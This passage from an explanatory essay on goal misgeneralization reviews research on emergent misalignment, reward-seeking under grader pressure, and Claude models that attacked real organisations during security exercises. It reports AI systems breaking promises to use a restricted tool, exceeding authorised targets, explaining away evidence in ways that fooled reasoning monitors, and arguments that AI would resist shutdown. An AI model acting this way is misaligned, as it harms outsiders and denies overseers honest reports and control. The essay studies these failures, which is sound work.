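Inoculation worked better when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the training instruction produced harmful answers 11.6% of the time when the model had trained on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. Instructions that only resembled the training instruction no longer had an effect on GPT-4.1. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped.

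One of the original controls, finetuning on insecure code presented as educational, also seems to lead to some harmful behavior. GPT-4.1 models finetuned this way gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

### Why the model learns a broad trait

Two policies fit the insecure-code data equally well. One writes flawed code but is otherwise a normal assistant, while the other is malicious in general. The data contain only coding requests, so they can't distinguish these policies, just as the CoinRun levels couldn't distinguish the coin from the wall. Training produced the malicious policy surprisingly often, a result that AI safety experts failed to predict in a survey described in Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026).

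One explanation is that many kinds of harmful behaviour share the same internal features. If the quickest way to make flawed code more likely is to strengthen a feature that also makes cruel advice more likely, both will increase. Betley and colleagues cite several supporting studies. One found that finetuning on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. In others, researchers could raise or lower misalignment by adding a single direction to the model's activations or removing it. This is good evidence about what changes inside the network, but it is less clear why the shared feature should be easiest to change when a narrower change would also fit the data.

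That second question is about optimisation. Intelligibberish, a blog, summarises a study in which the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbations. If that holds up, it would help explain why gradient descent finds the general solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower loss. This supports the same explanation, although a search over schedules for one finetuning task could easily have missed some. They also found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow finetuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. So the outcome depends partly on the model before finetuning, as it did for agents with different early goals.

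Dubiński and colleagues refine this account by proposing that models learn "conditional personas" as well as unconditional ones, which would explain the mixing experiments. Training on ordinary conversations penalises a model that is malicious everywhere, but not one that is malicious only when the context looks like code, because none of those conversations look like code. In the terms of the minimax regret work, the added conversations are distinguishing levels for ordinary questions, but there are none for ordinary questions in a coding format. The same reasoning predicts that adding ordinary questions in a coding format, with good answers, would remove that cue and leave any others in place.

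Betley and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is different from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviours are diffuse and not directed at any goal. This seems right, since a model that recommends a hitman in one answer and refuses a harmful request in the next isn't competently pursuing anything. But the training data is ambiguous in the same way, and in both cases what the model learns from it can be much broader than the designer had in mind.

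### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a language model can learn a more goal-like alternative to the intended task. A grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs. The model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two policies behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

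In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs. They finetuned the model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treat the grader's preference as an established fact, because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

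A single new belief wouldn't be enough. Suppose the documents claim that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants feature $f$ and the developer wants the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

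$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ that the developer prefers its opposite. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. Both copies read equally much about comprehensions, so the reminder effect cancels out.

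They tested the method on models with known dispositions. Three models had been finetuned to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each showed the largest gap for the party it had been trained to flatter. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests. This version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

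The main experiment used several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little. So the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to authorities in general.

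A test of honesty gave a starker result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
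| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke promises before it had read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. In the other column, the documents made the same model mostly honest by convincing it that graders reward honesty. That honesty is not very reassuring, since it might disappear if the model stopped believing this.

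Reward-seeking fits the definition of goal misgeneralization better than emergent misalignment does, because the model skilfully pursues a recognisable proxy. However, real graders make mistakes. When a grader rewards the wrong thing, the designers have specified the wrong reward, and siding with the grader is the behaviour that training rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification, so their measure doesn't identify the model's ultimate goal.

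We don't know how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference, but many other things might too.

### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

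Several groups are now trying to turn such observations into equations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* arrives at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let $z$ be 1 for an answer that shows some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and suppose a round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight $w$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The new average of the trait is the average of $wz$ divided by the average of $w$. Subtracting the old average gives

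$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The covariance is positive when the trait tends to occur in answers that training favours, so a trait can spread without causing the reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the tests that will grade them. These answers succeed 80% of the time and the others 50%, perhaps only because careful answers also tend to mention tests. If training gives successes a weight of 2 and failures a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.8 for answers that mention the tests and 1.5 for the rest. After one round, the share of answers that mention the tests rises to 11.8%. After ten rounds at the same success rates, it is about 41%. On language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed.

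Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the pressure behind an unwanted trait instead of training against the trait itself. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win with enough variety even if it starts out very rare.

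A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there, which starts with a probability of 1%, or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which starts at 0.01%. Each update doubles the weight of whatever succeeded. After 20 updates in a single environment, both have grown by a factor of about a million, so the habit keeps its hundredfold lead and ends up with 99% of the probability. If the 20 updates are spread over ten environments instead, each habit gets only two updates and grows fourfold, while the general strategy gets all 20 and ends up with 99%.

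The calculation assumes that when a model becomes more likely to think about the grader in one environment, it becomes more likely to do so in all the others by the same amount. Real networks will transfer less than that. The calculation also leaves out the intended goal of doing what the user wants, which is a general strategy too. Varied environments should help it just as much if it earns the same reward. Which strategy spreads faster then depends on how common each was at the start and how often graders reward something the user didn't want.

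If the prediction is right, varying the training environments may not help as much as varying the levels did in CoinRun. More varied environments separate what the user wants from what the grader rewards only when the two differ, and in those cases the model is rewarded for following the grader.

### Skilled agents that discounted the evidence

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

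The models' skills carried over well. They worked for ten hours or more at a time, dealt with obstacles that the exercise designers hadn't planned, and in several cases succeeded against real targets. But they mishandled the evidence about where they were. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

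The investigation looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5, which could recognise a real system but mostly didn't during the incident. When separate copies of the model saw the incident's outputs one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, in about 1% of its actions, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real.

This behaviour could be goal misgeneralization or just poor judgement, since an agent with the intended goal would also have attacked if it sincerely believed the targets were props. One can test this by changing the belief. Anthropic reran the model from a point shortly before a harmful step and added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on regardless stayed at about 45%. This is hard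 to explain as a factual mistake, and it suggests that the model gave too much weight to completing the task and too little to possible harm.

But possible harm did affect the model's behavior, which suggests the model was not responding only to the task. When it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

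The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. That looks more like bad judgement about permission than a wrong goal. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and stopped when it discovered the error. But in most reruns from similar points, it kept going.

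Goal misgeneralization could explain all this, though Anthropic's search of its training data doesn't confirm it. In a normal exercise, every machine the agent can reach is part of the exercise, so "solve the exercise" and "solve the exercise without harming outsiders" earn the same reward. If training included many such exercises, nothing in them would have favoured the second goal. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common over the reinforcement learning runs it examined. Adding more alignment training environments did reduce biased reasoning.

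The closed loop also seems to have played a part. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The model's own recent activity apparently made it more likely to continue, much as a robot's small errors carry it away from the states its demonstrations covered.

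Beliefs and goals are also harder to separate here than in a maze, because pursuing the task seems to have influenced what the model concluded. This makes monitoring harder. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to conclude that the environment was simulated.

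## Does the form of extrapolation predict when skills carry over and goals do not?

A policy network has no separate output for its goal. The same scores determine where the agent heads and how well it gets there, so a distortion far from the training data affects both. A simplified version of the mouse in the maze shows how. At a junction, let the mouse's preference for turning right over turning left be

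$$z = \lambda\,(w_c\,c + w_p\,p),$$

where $c$ is $+1$ if the route to the cheese goes right and $-1$ if it goes left, and $p$ does the same for the corner. The weights $w_c$ and $w_p$ come from training, and $\lambda$ is 1 for ordinary images. The mouse turns right with probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

In training the cheese is in the corner, so $c$ and $p$ always agree and only the sum of the weights matters. If the sum is 3, the mouse takes the correct turn 95% of the time. If the cheese is then placed to the left and the corner is to the right, a mouse with $w_p = 2.5$ and $w_c = 0.5$ heads for the corner 88% of the time, and a mouse with the weights swapped does so 12% of the time. Here $c$ and $p$ each take a value seen in training and only the combination is new, so neither linear growth nor drift towards a constant affects the result.

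If a strange background makes every feature ten times larger, $\lambda$ is 10 and each mouse heads for its own goal with near certainty. If the features instead shrink toward zero, $\lambda$ approaches 0 and both mice turn at random. The form of extrapolation therefore determines how decisively an agent pursues the goal set by its weights.

Skills that depend on timing are more fragile. Suppose a CoinRun agent jumps when $5n - 3$ is positive, where the feature $n$ rises from 0 to 1 as an obstacle gets closer. It normally jumps at $n = 0.6$. If the feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, the agent never jumps, and if it grows tenfold, the agent jumps far too early, when $n$ would normally be 0.06. Scaling shifts the point at which the agent jumps without changing the sign of its preferences. Real distortions won't scale every feature equally, but in this simple case the form of extrapolation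 predicts the reverse of goal misgeneralization, an agent that heads the right way but mistimes its jumps.

### Four kinds of shift

This suggests the hypothesis that the form of extrapolation explains why a policy loses skills when features are unfamiliar. The correlations and salience of features should then explain why it pursues the wrong goal when familiar features appear in new combinations. The table also includes two kinds of shift that may require little extrapolation.

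| Shift | Expected result | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar features | Distorted outputs and lost skill | CoinRun with altered contrast; the sphere world upside down | The agents stopped acting competently |
| Familiar features in new combinations | Intact skills, with salience deciding the goal | CoinRun with the coin moved; a yellow gem against a red line | The agents mostly pursued a proxy skilfully |
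| A missing goal cue | Behaviour that follows the remaining cues | CoinRun with an invisible coin; a gridworld after the monsters are gone | The agents carried on with the proxy |
| Familiar inputs with new consequences | The same actions as in training | A partner that visits spheres in a bad order; a permeable end wall | The agents acted as before |

Unwanted traits can fade on unfamiliar inputs too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied 12 language models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow finetuning. Prompts further from the finetuning data, as measured in the model's internal representation before that finetuning, were less likely to bring out misaligned answers. The models stayed competent on distant prompts, presumably because their earlier training still covered those prompts.

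The hypothesis requires agents to keep their skills when they face new combinations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this by also scoring their agents on the proxy goal, which they never used as a reward. Agents that did badly at the intended goal were still capable enough to pursue the proxy. In keys and chests, where a proxy is harder to define, the researchers counted keys. The distinguishing levels had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had collected too many.

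Robots provide a test outside these games. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested them on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, and changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene. In nearly every run, the arm still carried out the original task on the original object. In training, the scene had predicted the task as well as the instruction did, and the models had evidently learned to rely on the scene.

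*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed the goal cue. When the bottle of salad dressing was missing, the robot arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and grasped the air. When random letters replaced the instruction, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

Whether a model uses a cue seems to depend on whether training made it necessary. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified version of the robot model $\pi_0$ was given the instruction "do something" in place of every real one. It still succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on tasks that test object recognition, but in only 5.4% on tasks that *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes as testing goal-conditioned control, where the scene alone was not enough to identify the task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the reverse, models in which the instruction overrides what the camera shows. One of its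 tests moves a bowl, some cream cheese and a wine bottle and leaves their old places empty.

When only the consequences of an action change, extrapolation can't explain the first mistake, because a fixed network gives the same output for the same input. The clearest case is the agent that followed a misleading partner. Shah and colleagues report that the agent got no explicit reward for following, but its training included a side task of predicting the partner's relative position. This probably made the partner a salient feature. The agent's later inputs were less familiar because they included a run of penalties.

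### Cases that don't fit

The robot model w²VLA, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), shows almost the opposite pattern. Adding noise to its sensors lowered its success rate by about half a point, to 88.1%, while putting familiar objects in new places lowered it by 21.3 points, to 67.3%. The paper attributes the larger drop to the model's limited ability to adapt its movements to positions outside the training distribution.

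One can partly defend the hypothesis by asking what is unfamiliar to the network. Its vision component may have learned to ignore noise during earlier training on other images. A new position is more than a new combination for an arm, because the movement has to change by the right amount, and that amount may lie outside the range the network has learned. But this explanation comes after the result, and someone who had classified the two shifts by eye would have predicted both outcomes wrongly.

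Unfamiliar features can also cause errors in a consistent direction. For example, the age-prediction network apparently processed speckled noise as wrinkles. If such a network controlled an agent, the agent might appear to have acquired a new goal.

A default action can also look like a goal. In CoinRun, moving right is usually correct, so an agent that ignored its input would tend to move right. The arm that grasps the air may likewise just be replaying a movement.

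The line between skills and goals is also unclear for agents that set themselves intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it, which is a skill. An agent that misjudges this may pursue an impossible target, and an observer would mistake its lack of skill for a wrong goal.

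The hypothesis is therefore useful as a rough guide, but the form of extrapolation only partly predicts when skills carry over and goals do not. It helps to explain why an agent breaks down and what it does then, whereas a wrong goal depends on which features the network came to rely on. Few people know those features in advance for a large model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how language models generalize, and that their predictions rest on heuristics from past experiments.

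### Does uncertainty warn of a wrong goal?

A network that becomes less confident on unfamiliar images can abstain, but there is much less reason to expect such a warning when a goal misgeneralizes. The mouse that prefers the corner heads there with 88% probability, slightly below the 95% in training. That probability reflects how strongly the mouse prefers one turn to the other, so it can be high even if the designer wanted the other turn.

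In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such warnings in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and let it ask the expert for an action whenever it seemed uncertain.

They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's action probabilities, such as the highest probability or the entropy, and set the threshold for each from values recorded in training. All five methods did about equally well, and better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Apparently, the wall without a coin beside it was less familiar to the agent than the coin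 in the middle of the level.

Trinh and colleagues also used Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ greatly from them. It was barely better than the action probabilities when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels, but it did better when applied to the agent's internal features. However, asking the expert for help at random moments clearly beat the methods based on action probabilities and roughly matched those based on observations. Random requests at least came early enough for the expert to help.

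To estimate how much better a method could do, two controllers were trained directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. Both did far better than every other method. The controller given the raw image called on the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal features called on the expert less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of the time) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to call on the expert near ledges, where coins often were.

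Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, which is plausible because the coin added no information in training beyond what the wall provided. The evidence is indirect, though, because a controller may ignore information it doesn't need. Either way, a warning system built on an agent's features can't respond to something those features leave out, and the ignored cue is often what would have distinguished the two goals.

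In a 2026 follow-up led by Pavel Czempin, the expert took control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked when its highest action probability was low, so uncertainty was of some use. In the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated methods, including Deep-SVDD and an ensemble of several networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

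If an agent asks for help with a fixed probability $q$ at every step, the chance that it has asked by step $t$ is $1 - (1-q)^t$. With $q = 0.005$, that is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. An agent that hits the coin usually finishes before asking, while one that has missed it is likely to get help eventually. Plaut acknowledges that this works only because standing at the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, help would often come too late.

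An ensemble should help more when chance decides which feature a network learns. For example, disagreement among the agents that split between a red and a green line would reveal the ambiguity. If one feature is so salient that every copy learns it, they will all agree on the wrong goal.

In a wider research agenda, Plaut accepts that training can't settle every case. If a coffee-making robot has only worked on an uncluttered surface, its data don't determine whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut therefore wants agents to detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help or take a safe fallback action. In one theorem from this work, an agent with a mentor performs nearly as well as the mentor over time, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. This holds even if some mistakes are irreparable. In another, an agent without a mentor learns when to act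 and when to abstain, provided the reward for acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

Both results assume that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that similar situations call for similar actions. Under a measure based on pixels, a level with the coin behind the agent is very close to one with the coin ahead, but the right actions are opposite. The theorems would need a measure that treats those levels as far apart, and attempts to find one automatically in the CoinRun experiments failed. Plaut lists this as an open problem.

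Language models can at least be told when to be careful. Another project in the agenda prompted 12 models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or lacked information. On 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the option to quit from the effect of a general reminder about safety. A model with a wrong goal might also choose not to ask for help. To address this, Plaut proposes making asking for help part of training, with an agent designed to be uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask.

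### Do capabilities generalize further than goals?

Some researchers expect the combination of intact skills and wrong goals to become the normal result once AI systems are capable enough. Two essays from 2022 by members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the best-known version of this argument. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts it in terms of feedback, and Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, adds a picture of how such a system would develop. Together, the argument runs as follows:

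1. Reality corrects mistaken beliefs and poor skills. False predictions fail and bad plans don't work, whatever the agent is trying to achieve.
2. Many different tasks teach the same general skills, so training pushes a system towards them from many directions.
3. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the intended goal. Many goals fit the training equally well, and the same skills can serve any of them.
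4. A sufficiently skilled system will find options that its training never covered, and goals that agreed in training will then come apart.

Soares calls the stage at which skills carry over and goals do not the "sharp left turn". The main example is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes and produced general intelligence, but people used that intelligence to invent contraception. Soares adds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, so training that made it accept shutdown would tend to fail as well.

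*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, gives an example of how feedback differs for skills and goals. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. When it designs a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and correct it. Suppose instead that training meant to make the model nice also taught it to want people to depend on it. If the model notices this desire, it has no external result to check it against, so it will correct the desire only if its other desires favour doing so. The essay also argues that flawed training data usually still teach some skill, while flaws in the reward can select for the wrong values from the start.

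The experiments support the third premise much better than the first. In CoinRun, several goals fit the training levels, and the agent pursued the wrong one skillfully. But its weights were fixed during the test, so reality corrected neither its skills nor its goal. Its jumping carried over because the obstacles were of a familiar kind. The agent with the misleading partner was penalized but made no use of that feedback. When Claude models broke into real systems, they saw plenty of evidence that the systems were real and mostly explained it away. Reality corrects an agent's beliefs only if the agent takes the evidence seriously, and its goal can affect whether it does.

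*Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, a forum reply to the MIRI position, objects that the asymmetry is not inevitable, because developers choose the loss function and can use training to correct bad preferences as well as bad predictions. This is partly right, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels was such a correction. But an asymmetry remains, because someone has to build the feedback on goals, keep it running and get it right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on evaluations of its answers may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

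Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models are often small additions to a language model, which suggests that the language model already has most of the knowledge they need. Human writing contains a great deal of discussion of human values, so a model learns about them as part of learning about the world. People can also judge situations they couldn't create, and children know what they want long before they can get it. A system that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, whereas acting well under uncertainty requires balancing caution and exploration.

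These arguments make it likely that capable models will *understand* human values in new situations. They are weaker evidence that the models will act on that understanding, and Soares had said in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him. Millidge concedes that it isn't fully clear how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from learned habits. Millidge also warns that a policy trained hard against a reward model may find outcomes that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The essay's suggestion to assume the worst when unsure works only if the agent notices that it is unsure, which the CoinRun agent failed to do.

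If Millidge is right, good behaviour learned in one area should spread to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that it can in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations and significantly worse on three, and it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53.

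In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On the multi-domain conversations, rewarding general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits produced no significant improvement, so the topics alone don't explain the gains; the reward mattered too. The improvement outside health looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that trained values are always shallow.

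The main experiment with o3, in which later versions sided more with the grader, is evidence for the other side. It also suggests another reading of the OpenAI result, since a model might behave well across all these evaluations because it has learned what graders tend to reward. Giving models opposite beliefs about their graders could test this. Neither experiment compares how far values and skills carry over under the same shift, so neither can show that one carries over further than the other. There may be no single scale for measuring this. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested language models on several unfamiliar datasets throughout finetuning. After accounting for performance on familiar data, they found that better performance on one unfamiliar dataset could go with better or worse performance on another, depending on the model.

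The essay *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* suggests that much of the disagreement is about how independently the AI works. People can have firm preferences about things nobody knows how to do, such as making a super-plague, and a model can learn those preferences. As long as people take part in each step, they can also judge new options as they come up. An AI that, without human involvement, generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them keeps creating its own distribution shift. Experiments and logic would still expose its factual mistakes, but people could correct its goals only in the cases they noticed and understood.

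## The argument that amortised systems fail more gracefully than planners

The CoinRun agent does no explicit search when it acts. Some alignment researchers expect such systems to be safer in unfamiliar situations than systems that plan on the spot, because learned behaviour limits how far an agent can depart from what it has done before.

### Two ways to choose a chess move

A chess program can look for a good move by trying out continuations. It lists its legal moves, the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, and then scores the resulting positions. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking four turns ahead means considering about 810,000 sequences, and looking six turns ahead about 729 million, although practical programs skip most of them. In a situation $s$, such a program computes

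$$a^*(s) = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \hat{S}(s, a),$$

where $\hat{S}(s, a)$ is its estimate of how good the action or plan $a$ is. This makes it a planner, or direct optimiser. It starts a new search for every position.

A program can also learn from a collection $D$ of positions paired with good moves. Training chooses the weights $\phi$ of a network $f_\phi$ to minimise the average loss,

$$\phi^* = \underset{\phi}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s, a^*) \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(a^*, f_\phi(s))\big],$$

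and from then on the program just evaluates $f_{\phi^*}(s)$ once per move. This is an amortised system. To amortise a cost is to spread it out, and here one expensive round of training makes every later decision cheap. The planner optimises an action for the position on the board, whereas training optimises the weights for positions in the past.

Most strong systems combine amortisation with planning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, does this. One part of its network, the policy head, suggests moves to explore, and another, the value head, predicts who will win. A tree search spends more time on moves that the policy head rates highly or that lead to promising positions, and plays the move it has visited most. The policy head is then trained to predict how the search divided its visits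 among the moves, so it amortises the search. Without any search, the policy network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024).

### Why staying close to past behaviour might be safer

A planner that has the rules of chess needs no example games, and with enough computing time it can find moves that nobody has ever played. An amortised player has to learn from millions of games, and how well it plays in positions unlike the ones in those games depends on how far its network generalizes. No known network generalizes arbitrarily far, so the player's behaviour should stay fairly close to what it learned.

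With unlimited computing power, a planner would find the highest-scoring plan, whatever it involved, while an amortised system would only match its training data more closely. For example, if someone asked a model trained only to predict text to write a textbook from the year 2100, it would have no such book in its data. A better predictor would therefore write a more convincing version of what people today would put under that title. On this view, if the data contain almost nothing dangerous, more computation should make dangerous outputs rarer, and the remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly.

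Designers of a powerful planner have to get its scoring function exactly right, because the planner may push the score to extremes. With an amortised system, they can also influence behaviour through the training data. Such systems learn slowly and from many examples, so a sudden jump in ability is less likely.

However, the limits of function approximation restrict how far a network's skill extends, not necessarily its outputs. Although the diffusion policies that replayed their demonstrations fit the argument well, the ReLU networks whose outputs kept growing outside the training range don't. Even if such outputs mostly make an agent incompetent and therefore less dangerous, this doesn't protect against goal misgeneralization, in which the agent's skill does carry over.

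### Four meanings of "graceful"

Failing gracefully may mean that a system's performance declines slowly as conditions change, as when a chess network plays slightly worse in strange openings. By this measure, a planner with an accurate model should have the advantage over an amortised system, because it can work out a good move in a position unlike any it has met. Amortised systems' limited ability to work out actions in unfamiliar situations might make them safer, but it also makes them lose performance.

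Failing gracefully may instead mean that the harm stays limited, even if performance collapses. A delivery robot that stops in an empty field has failed completely but hurt nobody. The argument for amortised systems is mostly about limiting harm in this way.

A system can fail predictably and still fail badly. A robot that always turns left when its camera fails is predictable, but turning left may be a terrible choice. We can predict in general terms that a planner will do whatever scores best, but finding out what that is may take as much searching as the planner does itself. Predicting what an amortised system will do requires knowing how its network extrapolates and which features it relies on.

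Finally, a planner's failures may be easier to detect. A planner with a world model predicts the results of its actions, so an observer can compare the prediction with what happens, and can sometimes inspect the plan beforehand. An ordinary policy network makes no such prediction, and the CoinRun agent rarely seemed uncertain before ignoring the coin. Still, if a plan relies on an error in the planner's world model, the planner will predict success, and the mismatch will appear only after it has acted.

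### How a search finds mistakes in the score

The main reason to expect planners to do more harm is model exploitation, in which a planner chooses actions that score well only because its world model or scoring function is wrong about them. Some overrating follows from statistics alone, as it does when a value network picks the action with the highest estimate. If a planner compares $n$ equally good plans, and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score on average overrates its plan by

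$$\sigma n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\Phi'(x)\,dx,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-scoring plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | $1.5\sigma$ |
| 100 | $2.5\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.9\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.9\sigma$ |

The planner's overestimate of its plan's value grows slowly, and in this example it does no damage because every other plan was equally good.

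When plans differ in quality, choosing the one with the best score can still be a good idea. Suppose the plans' true values and the errors in their scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the chosen plan's lead over a typical plan is then real. The best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 above average, and its true value is about 1.8 above average. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 above average, and its true value is about 2.7 above average. Searching more plans therefore widens the gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value, but it also finds better plans.

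Search becomes harmful when the errors are largest for plans that are unfamiliar and bad. Suppose 99% of plans are familiar, with true values that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the planner scores these perfectly. The other 1% are unfamiliar and worth −2, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 5. If the planner compares 100 plans, one of them unfamiliar, it picks the unfamiliar one about 18% of the time and otherwise gets a plan worth about 2.5. If it compares 10,000 plans, about 100 are unfamiliar, and the highest score among these is around $-2 + 5 \times 2.5 = 10.5$, while the best familiar plan scores only 3.9. The planner then almost always chooses a plan worth −2, which is much worse than picking at random.

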